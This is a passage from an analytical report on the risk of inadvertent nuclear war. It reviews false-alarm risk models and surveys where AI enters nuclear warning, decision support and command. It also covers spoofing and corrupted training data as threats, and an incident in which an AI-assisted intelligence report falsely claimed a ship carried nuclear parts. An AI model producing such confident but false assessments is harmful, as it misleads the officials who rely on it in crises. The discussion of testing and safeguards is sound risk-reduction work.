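| Chance of a US–Russian crisis in a year | 0 to 6%, most likely 2% | Hellman's one to three events in 50 years |
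| Length of a crisis | 13 to 30 days | The Cuban missile crisis |
| Mean time to resolve a low-level alarm | 1 to 6 minutes, most likely 3.5 | Wallace, Crissey and Sennott's work |
| Chance that a leader launches, in calm times | 0 to 100%, averaging 33% | The Norwegian rocket of 1995, when nobody launched |
| Chance that a leader launches, in a crisis | 0 to 100%, averaging 50% | No cases |

Barrett and colleagues drew 10,000 sets of values from these ranges and calculated the yearly probability of war for each. They did this twice because analysts disagree about whether a leader would ever believe an alarm in calm times.

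| Yearly probability of inadvertent war | Leaders might believe an alarm at any time | Leaders believe alarms only in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Median | 0.009 | 0.003 |
| 90% interval | 0.0002 to 0.07 | 0.00001 to 0.05 |

The means are higher than the medians because a minority of draws combine several values that make war more likely. Barrett and colleagues shortened the published article by moving many inputs to an online supplement, but its results are the same as those in their preprint.

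Crises account for about half of the mean risk, although the inputs imply that the two countries spend only about half a day a year in crisis on average. In this model, a day of crisis is therefore several hundred times as dangerous as a calm day.

The top of the range in the right-hand column looks too high. If war can start only in a crisis, it can't be more likely than a crisis. The chance of a crisis exceeds 5% a year in only about 4% of draws, so an upper limit of 5% for war would mean that nearly every crisis led to war in the draws where crises are most likely. The estimate is probably too high because the model multiplies the rate of launches during a crisis by the share of time spent in crisis. Suppose that a crisis comes once in 50 years and has enough false alarms for three mistaken launches. The model would put the chance of war at 6% a year, but the first launch would start the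 war, so the true figure can't exceed 2%.

### Moving submarines and lowering alert

Barrett and colleagues used the model to test two ways of reducing the risk. In the first, one or both countries keep their missile submarines far enough from the other's coast that the submarines' missiles would take as long to arrive as land-based ones. In the second, which Pavel Podvig proposed, a country secretly takes its forces off alert for part of the time (half the time in this test) and can't launch on a false alarm during those periods. The figures are median yearly probabilities.

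| | Leaders might believe an alarm at any time | Leaders believe alarms only in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.009 | 0.003 |
| One country moves its submarines | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| Both move their submarines | 0.003 | 0.0003 |
| One country lowers its alert half the time | 0.007 | 0.002 |
| Both lower their alert half the time | 0.005 | 0.001 |

Moving the submarines helps so much because the model gives Russia practically no time to decide when an attack seems to come from a nearby submarine. When *w* is zero, exp(–*w*/*y*) is 1, so every such alarm stays unresolved. Decision time affects only the crisis branch, so the risk falls tenfold when leaders believe alarms only in a crisis and threefold otherwise. The result for part-time alert mostly follows from the assumption that both countries are unable to launch half the time, so they make about half as many mistakes.

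Both measures carry risks that the model leaves out. A country that promised to keep its submarines away could break that promise in order to launch a surprise attack. Part-time alert is safe only while the other side can't tell when the forces are off alert, and Barrett and colleagues warn that one country might learn to tell before the other does. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (2020), where the three worked, said that the effect of both measures on other risks, including intentional nuclear war, needs further analysis.

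### Why halving false alarms doesn't halve the risk

Barrett and colleagues also tried lower alarm rates, and found that the risk fell by a smaller proportion than the number of alarms. This result comes mostly from how the model estimates the probability of events that have never happened, so it is weak evidence against the hope that better software will make nuclear war less likely.

The model has to estimate how often officers promote a false alarm to the highest level, and it treats this as never having happened. It starts by assuming that every probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely, then updates on the record. After *n* alarms without a promotion, the distribution is

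*f*(*p*) = (1 + *n*)(1 – *p*)^*n*

and the average estimate is 1/(*n* + 2).

Suppose there have been two serious alarms a year for 37 years. With 74 alarms on record, the estimated chance of promotion is 1/76, and the expected number of promotions is 2/76, or about 0.026, a year. If there had been only one alarm a year, the record would contain 37 alarms, the estimated chance of promotion would be 1/39, and the expected number of promotions would still be about 0.026 a year. Halving the number of alarms lowers the estimated risk by less than 3%, because it also halves the evidence that officers stop them.

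The full model shows a weaker version of this effect, because other parts of it don't depend on the number of past alarms. But Barrett and colleagues applied the lower rate to the whole period since 1975, so their test shows what we should believe if false alarms had always been rarer. If false alarms were halved only from now on, officers would still have stopped 74 past alarms, so the estimated chance of promotion would stay at 1/76 and the expected number of promotions would halve to 0.013 a year.

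For a decision about new software, then, the effect is almost entirely an artefact. The one real concern behind it is that officers who dismissed 74 alarms from a system they distrusted might believe the first alarm from a new system they trust.

The same method also has the odd consequence that the modelled risk rises if a famous alarm was less serious than people thought. Barrett and colleagues count the 1995 alarm as one case in which a leader considered launching and didn't, which gives an average launch probability of 1/3. If the alarm never reached President Yeltsin, as Podvig thinks, there are no such cases, so the average would rise to 1/2 and the modelled risk in calm times would rise by 50%. The model also seems to count that alarm when estimating how leaders respond, but not when estimating how often alarms reach them.

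### How the estimates compare

Researchers have also estimated the chance of nuclear war from all causes. In *What Are the Odds?*, Lundgren (2018, first published in 2013) used Bayes' theorem to look back over 66 years and put the expected probability of nuclear war in that time above 50%, or a little over 1% a year at a constant rate. Hellman also arrived at about 1% a year in a later book chapter, *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*. At that rate, a child born today would be more likely than not to experience a nuclear war during an 85-year life.

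| Estimate | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Marsh | Two overlapping false alarms, launch under attack | Below 0.005% a year |
| Wallace and colleagues | A false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack, launch on warning | About 50% in each lengthy crisis |
| Hellman, 2008 | Full-scale war from a crisis over Cuba | 0.02% to 0.5% a year |
| Barrett and colleagues | US or Russian launch on a false alarm | Mean 2%, median 0.9% a year |
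| Lundgren | Nuclear war by any route | Above 50% in 66 years |
| Hellman, later | Nuclear war by any route | About 1% a year |

Barrett and colleagues' mean estimate for false alarms alone is twice Hellman's estimate for all causes, so the two are hard to reconcile. Their agreement to within a factor of ten isn't strong confirmation, because Barrett and colleagues took their crisis rate from Hellman.

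Here too, the absence of a nuclear war is weak evidence that the yearly probability is low. Barrett and colleagues checked their model against the 37 years from 1975 to 2012 and found that a record that long would rule out, with 95% confidence, only a yearly probability above 8%. The chance of 37 years without a nuclear war is 47% if the yearly probability is 2%, and 96% if it is 0.1%.

Years without war should still make the highest estimates less plausible. Suppose we think the yearly risk is equally likely to be 0.1%, 1% or 5%, which averages about 2%. After 37 years without war, the 5% figure looks much less plausible and the average falls to about 0.9%. Barrett and colleagues used the peaceful record as a check but didn't update their final result on it. Doing so should lower their result by less than in this example, because their model already partly accounts for the alarms that nobody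 acted on.

Baum and colleagues gave no estimate, concluding that any figure would require considerable guesswork. They describe 14 ways in which a nuclear war could begin, divided by whether the side that fires first knows it is doing so or believes it is retaliating. One could in principle estimate the probabilities from their 60 historical incidents, but that would require judging how close each incident came to war, and experts disagree sharply about this. Some think many came quite close, while others think none has since 1945.

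### Objections to counting failures

One objection is that the inputs are old. NORAD stopped releasing its counts in the mid-1980s, so even a recent estimate has to rely on data from the sensors and procedures in use when Marsh was writing. The count for 1983 was six times the count for 1977, so we can't assume that later counts stayed in the same range.

The crisis rate is also out of date. In 2013, Barrett and colleagues thought it was probably too high, because relations with Russia were better than they had been with the Soviet Union. Russia has since annexed Crimea and invaded Ukraine. If just one month a year of the war in Ukraine counted as a crisis, the crisis branch would be about 50 times as large, with a mean of about one inadvertent war every two years. No such war has happened, so either the war in Ukraine hasn't been a crisis in the model's sense or the model overestimates how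 dangerous a crisis is. It is plausible that the war doesn't count, because Barrett and colleagues had in mind nuclear alerts like those of 1962.

The models, including that of Barrett and colleagues, also assume that false alarms are equally frequent in calm and in crisis. But a crisis brings more aircraft, submarines and test launches for the sensors to misread. If false alarms are more frequent in a crisis, the models understate the risk.

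For a study of automation, the most important objection to these models is that they assume leaders and adversaries never change their behaviour. The chance of a crisis is a fixed input, so a safer warning system can't make leaders bolder. Decision time is also fixed, so leaders can't give up any of it, as they do in the example above. Nor can an adversary become more willing to attack a country that has lowered its alert. Suppose part-time alert reduces the yearly risk of inadvertent war from 0.9% to 0.5%. It is worth having only if it adds less than 0.4 percentage points to the risk of a deliberate attack, and a fault tree of false alarms can't be used to estimate that increase.

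Hellman responds to the general complaint about guesswork by arguing that even a very rough number can be useful. A risk of 1 in 100 million a year would be acceptable, while 1 in 100 would not, so an estimate that is wrong by a factor of ten can still show whether the risk is acceptable. He adds that we can learn from partial failures. Concorde had a perfect safety record until its crash in 2000, but its tyres had failed at least ten times as often as those of slower aircraft. More than a tenth of those failures had punctured a fuel tank, so anyone who had studied the tyres could have seen the danger.

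This is a good defence of the method, but the comparison makes the nuclear data look more reliable than they are. Airlines could count burst tyres and punctured tanks, whereas Hellman had to judge how likely the crew of the Soviet submarine B-59 were to use its nuclear torpedo. Hellman suggests a chance of around 25%, because one of two officers reportedly wanted to use it. Witnesses disagree about whether the captain gave the order.

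Barrett and colleagues advise readers to give less weight to particular values than to ranges and overall trends. Errors in the assumed values affect comparisons between policies less than they affect estimates of total risk. If the true chance of a crisis were a tenth of what they assumed, and leaders believed alarms only in a crisis, the total risk would fall by about a factor of ten. Moving both countries' submarines would still cut the remaining risk by about 90%. The 90% figure would no longer hold if moving the submarines changed how either government behaved in a crisis.

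## Where AI is used in nuclear warning and command

Most estimates of the risk of war by false alarm rely on alarm counts from the early 1980s. Governments have since replaced much of the equipment that produced those alarms, and some of the newer software uses AI. The limited public evidence suggests that the United States already uses AI on some sensor data and in staff work that supports its nuclear commanders. There is no good public evidence that any country lets AI order a launch.

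Claims about these systems vary a lot in strength. Here, "deployed" means in service, "funded" means a government is paying for it, "announced" means officials have said they want it, and "alleged" means outsiders claim it without official confirmation.

### The United States

| Function | Automated before machine learning | What is changing | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor processing | Software picks out launches and tracks missiles | Simple machine learning in some sensors | Deployed, according to outsiders |
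| Combining satellite and radar data | Computers merge feeds, and officers compare them | Machine learning to find aircraft | Deployed for air defence; nothing public for missiles |
| Threat assessment | Preset thresholds raise the level of alert | AI could help to check and present evidence | Proposed, with no known programme |
| Decision support | Databases and prepared strike options | AI analysis of large data streams | Deployed, but officials haven't said for what |
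| Planning | Computers help match weapons to targets | AI help with nuclear targeting | Alleged |
| Communications | Equipment encrypts and relays orders | Digital equipment replaces analogue | Funded, with no known AI |
| Launch | Computers prepare and guide missiles | Nothing known | Policy requires human action |

Sensor processing has been partly automatic since the 1950s, when air-defence computers began turning radar returns into aircraft tracks. Sources disagree about whether it uses AI yet. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes existing warning systems as "semi-automated" and treats AI as a possible improvement. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command*, an undated policy memo, reports that early-warning sensors already use simpler forms of AI, but gives no examples.

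Both may be describing the same equipment. If a program learned from past launches to distinguish rocket exhaust from sunlight, an engineer might call it machine learning, while an official might just call it automation. The memo's claim is plausible for small classifiers of this kind, but it isn't evidence that a language model is being used to detect missiles.

The Space Force is building a new generation of infrared warning satellites, and the Pentagon is putting a larger network of small satellites into low orbit to track missiles that manoeuvre. They will produce more data than operators can review, so the pressure to automate the sorting will probably grow.

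The best-known American example of AI combining data is Pathfinder, an air defence program that NORAD began using around 2020. It applies machine learning to military and civilian radar data to find aircraft that operators might miss. Similar software could merge satellite and radar readings of a missile launch, but no official seems to have confirmed that any does.

Strategic Command's statements about AI have become more confident. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), a speech by its director, Daryl Kimball, quotes two of them. In October 2024 the commander said that advanced AI and data analysis "provide decision advantage and improve our deterrence posture". In March 2026 the commander's successor said that AI and machine learning "are now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission".

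In March 2025, General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told the Senate that the command would use AI to speed up human decisions. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) quotes him as saying there were opportunities to "bridge the gap toward adopting AI/ML into the nuclear systems architecture". This suggests that the nuclear systems themselves had little AI at that point.

The 2026 statement doesn't support the conclusion that the gap closed within a year. It appeared in a passage about building an "AI-first" workforce and referred to interpreting "vast data streams". The command also plans conventional operations, studies foreign arsenals and maintains equipment, and the statement could be true even if the command used AI only for these tasks.

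There is less evidence that AI is used in planning. Kimball says AI integration may extend to nuclear targeting, but gives no confirmed case. Kimball also cites a 2021 prediction by the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence that AI would automate some of the steps between a sensor and a weapon. This prediction doesn't show that a programme exists, so the claim about targeting remains an allegation.

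In communications, the main change is from analogue to digital equipment. Until 2019, one of the networks that carry launch orders still stored data on eight-inch floppy disks. Hays writes that digital systems could be faster and more resilient, but are vulnerable to cyberattack in ways the old ones weren't. They would also make it easier to add AI later.

### What the money pays for

The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2025 that American nuclear forces would cost $946 billion over ten years, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). The budget office allotted about $79 billion of this to modernising command, communications and early-warning systems, but didn't list spending on AI separately.

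Even the Pentagon may struggle to keep track of where AI is used in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). The Federation of American Scientists counts more than 200 components in NC3. Hays writes that Strategic Command nominally leads it, but that several other organisations still hold many of the responsibilities. A supplier could add a classifier to one component without anyone assessing how it affects the others.

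In *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*, Shanahan (2026) repeats the warning that the greatest risks may come from AI outside nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), and adds that it could speed up commanders' decisions. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* reports that militaries already use AI for intelligence analysis, targeting and decision support in conventional wars, including those in Ukraine and Iran.

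The agency that maintains the nuclear warheads also uses AI in simulations of how they age. A mistake in these simulations might lead to a bad maintenance decision or leak technical data, but engineers would have months to find it.

### Russia

Russia has been replacing its Soviet-era warning satellites and radars. The new systems process data automatically, but it isn't publicly known whether they use machine learning. This matters because Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine lists reliable information about a missile attack as one condition for nuclear use. The president decides whether to use the weapons, but the doctrine doesn't define reliable information or specify whether a computer's assessment would be enough.

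The clearest Russian statements about AI concern tasks outside warning and command. The commander of the missile forces, Sergei Karakaev, has said that robots with AI will help guard missile bases, which puts them in the announced category. Russia is also testing Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear-armed torpedo that would have to navigate across an ocean by itself, but only after somebody had ordered its launch. The known design of the Perimeter retaliation system, which writers often mention in discussions of AI, relies on fixed rules and duty officers. Claims that it now uses AI are unconfirmed.

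### China

China is building much of its warning system for the first time. The Pentagon's 2025 report on Chinese military power says that China's infrared satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch, and that an alert reaches a command centre within three or four minutes. The Pentagon thinks China wants to be able to launch on warning, which it calls an "early warning counterstrike" posture.

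Those times imply a lot of automatic processing, but they don't require AI, and a person could still check a screen before the alert goes out. Chinese military writers have long discussed "intelligentised" warfare, in which every part of an armed force uses AI, but that is a general ambition, and no Chinese official seems to have confirmed using AI in nuclear warning. The satellites appear to be deployed, but that they use AI is at most alleged.

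China can design machine learning into a new system more easily than engineers can add it to one from the 1960s. But a new system has little past data to learn from, which was also the problem with the Soviet satellites behind Petrov's false alarm in 1983.

### The other nuclear-armed states

Britain relies heavily on American missile warning and hosts one of the American system's five radar sites, so AI in the American network could affect British decisions even if Britain installed none. France says little about its command system beyond its commitment to human control. Almost no reliable public evidence exists about AI in nuclear warning or command in India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea. India, Pakistan and Israel use or are developing AI for conventional forces, but this isn't a good guide to how they handle nuclear weapons.

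This lack of evidence shouldn't be reassuring, because governments have reasons to hide both weaknesses in their warning systems and strengths that an enemy might try to defeat. Outsiders can't easily check for either, since a radar looks the same whatever software it runs.

### What governments have promised

Several governments have promised to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, but their wording differs in ways that matter.

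| Commitment | Key wording | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2022, repeated in 2025 | A human "in the loop" wherever an action is critical to "informing and executing" the president's nuclear decisions | Policy, which a president can change |
| US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 | AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards" | A statement of policy, not a ban |
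| Britain, 2022 | "human political control of our nuclear weapons" at all times | Allows for AI in strategic systems |
| United States, Britain and France, 2022 | "human control and involvement" in actions critical to "informing and executing" nuclear decisions | Not binding |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Covers only the decision |
| UN General Assembly, 2025 | Calls for human control over nuclear command systems that use AI | Not binding |
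| Trump and Xi, November 2026 | No "major military operation" without "a human being involved" | Known mainly from one official's account |

The American, British and French statements are the broadest national ones because they include the word "informing". Warning officers inform a president's decision, so on a natural reading the commitment covers their work too. It requires a person to take part but doesn't limit what the software may do. An officer who only glances at an AI assessment before forwarding it would arguably meet the commitment.

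Congress's wording is more specific about weapons and orders. It mentions the working of weapons systems, "the validation of communication from command authorities" and the need for positive human action to carry out a president's decision. This should discourage anyone from letting AI authenticate a launch order by itself, but none of the three examples is about warning.

In February 2023 the United States published a declaration on the responsible military use of AI that included the promise about "informing and executing" nuclear decisions. The version that other countries joined that November left the promise out. A document from a conference in Seoul in September 2024 restored the language, but China didn't endorse it. Two months later Xi and Biden agreed on the narrower promise about the decision itself. China may have objected to the word "informing", but it could have had other reasons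 for not endorsing the Seoul document.

The UN resolution goes further than the Biden–Xi understanding because it concerns command, control and communications systems as a whole. More than a hundred states voted for it, while the United States and Russia voted against. Russia has made no public promise comparable to the American one.

The latest agreement on military AI, between the US and China, is also the vaguest. In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to set up an AI safety channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The White House expected the first meeting by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The two presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" (AsiaOne,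 *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

Bessent's account didn't mention nuclear weapons, although a nuclear strike would surely count as a major military action. The Shenzhen understanding is broader than the 2024 one because it also covers conventional attacks. But it may be weaker, because someone can be "involved" in an operation without controlling it. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

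Neither government seems to have withdrawn the 2024 understanding, and Cotton repeated the American promise after Trump returned to office. But Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) notes that governments have found it fairly easy to disavow an AI that launches weapons by itself, but have not formally committed to renouncing one. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces expired in February 2026, so Washington and Moscow have no existing agreement to which they could add such a commitment.

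### What a human in the launch decision leaves out

A mistaken launch caused by a processing error could still be consistent with Biden and Xi's promise to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control, and probably with the broader American promise as well. Suppose that software merges satellite and radar data and, because of such an error, reports forty incoming missiles with 97% confidence. A second program summarises the intelligence and ranks the president's options. An officer approves each report, the president chooses the first option, and the launch crews turn their keys.

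A promise about the launch decision does not cover the use of AI in warning and decision support. A rule would have to cover those earlier steps to prevent an inadvertent launch like this one. It might require that officers can see each sensor's data separately from the AI's assessment, or forbid the software from raising the alert level by itself.

Shanahan distinguishes nuclear command and control, the exercise of authority over the forces, from NC3, which includes the hardware and software that make this possible. Promises to keep humans in control are mainly about authority, while AI is mostly entering through the software. He acknowledges that other nuclear states don't make this distinction, which could make it harder to negotiate rules based on it.

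Verification is also difficult, because an inspector who can count missiles in silos can't easily tell whether a president relied on an AI summary. The Federation of American Scientists warns that countries may have no way to check that others keep their nuclear weapons under human control. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that international agreements need to turn the principle of human control into operational safeguards. Perry World House is fairly optimistic about such agreements. It argues that armed forces adopt new technology slowly, so rules agreed now would stay relevant for years even though AI is changing quickly.

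### Reviews and tests

A fail-safe review is a broad, independent check of whether nuclear systems are as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. The United States carried one out in the early 1990s, and Congress ordered another in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2022. The act passed about a year before ChatGPT appeared, so Congress probably did not have language models in mind.

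The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear-armed state to conduct new reviews that deal directly with AI. It argues that older reviews could assume that systems mostly behave as their designers intended, that engineers can test them adequately and that human judgement is central to decisions. Any of these assumptions could fail with AI. No government appears to have adopted such reviews.

The Federation of American Scientists' memo proposes that several US defence and nuclear agencies write a more technical framework, which the Pentagon's AI office and Strategic Command would then apply. Testers would measure how often a model generates false information under realistic conditions. They would watch operators use it while tired, distracted or under pressure, and they would attack it with corrupted data and hidden instructions. The memo also recommends that the AI office and the Pentagon's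 research agency, DARPA, join the council that oversees nuclear weapons programmes. There is no public sign that the government has adopted the framework.

Such testing would be useful, but it could not easily show that false alarms are rare enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier examines 1,000 suspicious heat sources a day. An error rate of 1 in 10,000 would produce a false alarm every ten days on average. To limit false alarms to one in ten years, the rate would have to be below about 1 in 3.7 million. Testers would need roughly 11 million independent cases without an error to be 95% confident of that.

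Engineers could generate that many cases only by simulation, and the result would depend on how well the simulation matched reality. Testing for missed detections is even harder, because nobody has data from a real nuclear attack. They can use missile tests and space launches instead, but these usually involve one rocket at a time in peacetime.

A second sensor would make the requirement much easier to meet, but testers would need to check whether the two systems fail on the same cases. Shared failures are more likely if both systems learned from the same simulated data. A government could do this without a treaty and without revealing anything to its adversaries, and would reduce its own risk of a mistaken launch even if no other country did the same.

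## How AI could strengthen or weaken crisis stability

Analysts who disagree about AI and nuclear crises are often arguing about different things, such as how often a warning system is wrong, how a president reacts to a warning, or whether a country's missiles would survive an attack. The crisis models have a separate quantity for each of these, so we can work out which one AI would change if a given argument is right, and in which direction. The size of the change is much harder to estimate. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, thinks there is too little evidence for even a weak empirical claim about the overall effect.

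### Fewer errors and more time

According to Agahi, the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine learning software for the US Space Force in 2024 to reduce false missile tracks. The software uses features such as an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is likely to be a missile. Agahi also describes proposals to compare the heat of a suspected launch with that of known missiles, and to look for odd patterns in sensor readings that suggest broken equipment. All would lower the false-alarm rate in the models of imperfect warning.

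However, a system that requires a close match with known missiles may reject a new one that isn't in its library. A system that looks for broken equipment avoids this problem, but it would have caught the failed chip of June 1980 only if it had also monitored the messages between command posts.

Horowitz argues that recognising a launch faster could give leaders more time to deliberate. This gain is limited because radars can't detect a missile from Russia until about ten minutes into its flight, however fast the computers are. AI could shorten only the work around the sensors, such as conferences and briefings. Suppose these take six of the thirteen minutes left after subtracting the time needed for radar confirmation and the launch procedure. Halving them would give the president ten minutes to decide instead of seven. That would be an improvement unless leaders or opponents used up the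 time saved, as in the example of unresolved alarms.

The case for decision support is similar. Agahi thinks AI could give officials a clearer picture of a threat by combining information from several sources. Horowitz points out that tired, angry or badly trained people make deadly mistakes in war, and that algorithms might prevent some of them. For example, good software might show a president that no radar has confirmed an attack, and estimate how many weapons would survive if the president waited. In Barrett and colleagues' fault tree, this would lower the chance that a leader launches on a false alarm. That chance is an assumption, so nobody could yet measure the improvement.

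### Learning from attacks that never happened

No data exist from a real nuclear missile attack, so engineers will have to train warning software on simulations, according to *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Cefalu and colleagues, 2023). These simulations depend on intelligence about other countries' missiles, and if the intelligence is wrong, the software learns the wrong patterns. A model trained too closely on known Russian and Chinese missiles might misclassify a new North Korean one. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) describes the difference between peacetime and crisis data as one of the key obstacles to using AI safely in nuclear decisions.

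In most of the models, a sensor has one false-alarm rate and one detection rate. A machine learning system's rates can change with conditions, which change most in a crisis, when countries disperse their aircraft and jam each other's radars. Leaders who knew only the peacetime rates would then trust alarms too much.

Falcone and colleagues add that a long run of correct "no attack" reports will persuade operators that a system is more accurate than it is. A program that always reported "no attack" would have been right every day since the first missile-warning radars went into service. A long record without false alarms is good evidence of a low false-alarm rate in peacetime, but it is not evidence that the system would detect an attack.

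This problem is probably worse for judging what a launch means than for detecting it, since a rocket's exhaust is just as hot in a crisis as in peacetime. Agahi similarly writes that AI may detect launches well but may lack the political and military context needed to tell whether a launch is a threat.

### When two sensors make the same mistake

Requiring satellites and radars to agree works well only if their errors are independent. The table shows what happens if some of their false alarms have a common cause. It assumes a crisis where the chance of an attack is 1 in 1,000, and two sensors with the same error rates as the less accurate one in the Bayesian example. Each detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on 0.1% of occasions when there is no attack.

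| Share of false alarms with a common cause | False alarms from both sensors, per million occasions | Chance that an alarm from both is real |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 99.9% |
| 1% | 11 | 99% |
| 10% | about 100 | 91% |
| All | about 1,000 | 50% |

Even a small overlap in the causes of two sensors' false alarms removes most of the benefit of checking one against the other. If one false alarm in ten has a common cause, both sensors give a false alarm at the same time about a hundred times as often as they would if their errors were independent.

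Satellites and radars use different physics, which keeps this overlap small. AI could increase it in at least three ways. Engineers might train both classifiers on the same simulated attacks, so that both learn the same mistake. A program might lower the radar's threshold in the part of the sky where a satellite has reported a launch, which makes the radar more likely to "confirm" a false report. Or a language model might read the satellite alert and write an intelligence assessment that mentions signs of an attack. Under the old NORAD formula, in which any two of satellites, radars and intelligence were enough for high confidence, the satellite alert would then be counted twice.

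Engineers could avoid some of this by keeping the classifiers separate, but software that reads the raw data from both sensors together can find a faint missile that neither would report alone. A country that wants the best possible detection will therefore be tempted to merge the data early, though keeping the data separate for longer would better protect it from false alarms. It could also do both and show officers the merged result beside the separate ones.

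Falcone and colleagues compare the safeguards in the nuclear system to slices of Swiss cheese, which stop an accident unless the holes line up. They think the option to launch under attack makes the safeguards more likely to fail together, because it gives everyone a reason to trust the first warning. No known false alarm has come from two AI systems making the same mistake. The closest precedents are the alarms of 1979 and 1980. In each, one error put false missiles on the screens of several command posts.

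### Forged warnings

An opponent could also cause errors on purpose. Falcone and colleagues discuss "spoofing", which means feeding false data into a computer system. This could hide real missiles or make fake ones appear. They think a major nuclear power is more likely to hide missiles, to leave its victim less time to respond. A weaker state or a terrorist group is more likely to fake an attack, perhaps to start a war between two other countries.

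Error rates from testing are a poor guide to the risk that an attacker will deliberately trigger a false alarm. A classifier might misread only one natural signal in a million, but an attacker who discovers that signal can send it at any time. In the models, another player would then choose the false-alarm rate, which would no longer be a fixed property of the sensor. That player would presumably wait for a crisis, when leaders are most likely to believe an alarm.

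Forgery can weaken deterrence even if nobody launches by mistake, because a government that suspects tampering may doubt a true warning. Falcone and colleagues warn that an attacker could combine a real strike with cyberattacks to create this doubt. The danger is greatest for a country that relies on launching before its missiles are hit.

Older computers are vulnerable to forged data too. Machine learning adds new weaknesses, such as training data that an opponent has corrupted, but it may also help defenders. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, mention cybersecurity for nuclear command systems as one area where the Pentagon has kept adopting AI.

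### Reports that seem more reliable than they are

In a 2024 article, Scharre and Depp argued that using AI in the nuclear chain of command brought both opportunities and risks. In June 2026, they reported that the Pentagon's nuclear uses of AI were "clearly taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. They also welcomed China's agreement with the United States on human control of nuclear weapons, a step they had called for in 2024. If they are right about the Pentagon's priorities, AI is more likely to affect a nuclear decision soon through an intelligence report than through a missile-warning screen.

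A recent incident shows how this could happen. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes a report that circulated in the US military during the war with Iran in spring 2026. The report, by an analyst who had used AI, wrongly stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. According to *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026), military planes were already in the air when someone found the error, and one source thought the incident had "almost started a war".

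The evidence is fairly weak, since the story relies on four anonymous sources, and Keating notes that it's unclear how the analyst used AI or how the error came to light. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad analysts have always left out the uncertainty in their sources. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident in an assessment and harder to see where the data came from. In the models, such a report raises the estimated chance of an attack before any sensor gives an alarm, which makes leaders more likely to believe a false alarm.

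Even an accurate AI warning can weaken crisis stability if officials misread it. *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (Slovic and Lin, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which an AI system correctly detects mobile missile launchers moving, and a worried official interprets this as possible preparation for an attack. The launchers might instead be moving because their owner fears an attack. Chernavskikh and Palayer (2025), in SIPRI's *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*, argue that AI can predict where a ballistic missile will land much better than it can infer what a government intends. A commentary from the Singapore research institute RSIS (2026) cites China's exercises around Taiwan in May 2024. Other governments could see the ships and aircraft but couldn't tell whether China was sending a political signal or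 preparing for war, and faster detection would not have helped.

Slovic and Lin focus mainly on human judgement under overload. Warnings, images and interpretations can now arrive faster than people can absorb them. Leaders also suffer from "psychic numbing", meaning that their feelings don't increase in proportion to the number of victims. Better information can't fix this, because people can know a death toll without giving it proper weight. Slovic and Lin therefore want institutional safeguards that protect leaders from their own worst impulses.

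*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports a survey of nearly 3,000 American adults. Respondents read about a winnable ground war with Iran and could choose to end it sooner with a nuclear strike on a city. In separate groups, 31.6% supported a strike that would kill 100,000 civilians and 27.6% supported one that would kill 2 million. When respondents later saw both strikes side by side, support for the larger one fell to 5.1%, but support for using one or the other rose to 40%, because the smaller strike now looked moderate.

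This effect is a good reason to worry about software that ranks options. A menu that pairs a terrible option with a slightly less terrible one could make nuclear use seem reasonable, even if every number is correct. But the respondents were members of the public answering a hypothetical question, and no AI was involved. Paper briefing books can have the same flaw, and a designer who knew about the effect could put "wait" at the top of the list.

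Psychic numbing would also affect brinkmanship. In the first example of Powell's formula, a state's resolve was 2%. If its leader felt that a nuclear war would be only a quarter as bad as it really would be, resolve would rise to about 8%, and the leader would accept four times the risk for the same stakes.

### War at machine speed

Armed forces want AI partly because it lets them act faster than an opponent. According to Horowitz, this speed might make a government worry that it could lose a conventional war before it had time for a considered decision about nuclear weapons. It might then give commanders advance authority to use them, or prepare to launch on warning. Chernavskikh and Palayer add that conventional and nuclear forces often share satellites and command links, so a fast conventional attack on those systems could look like the start of a nuclear attack.

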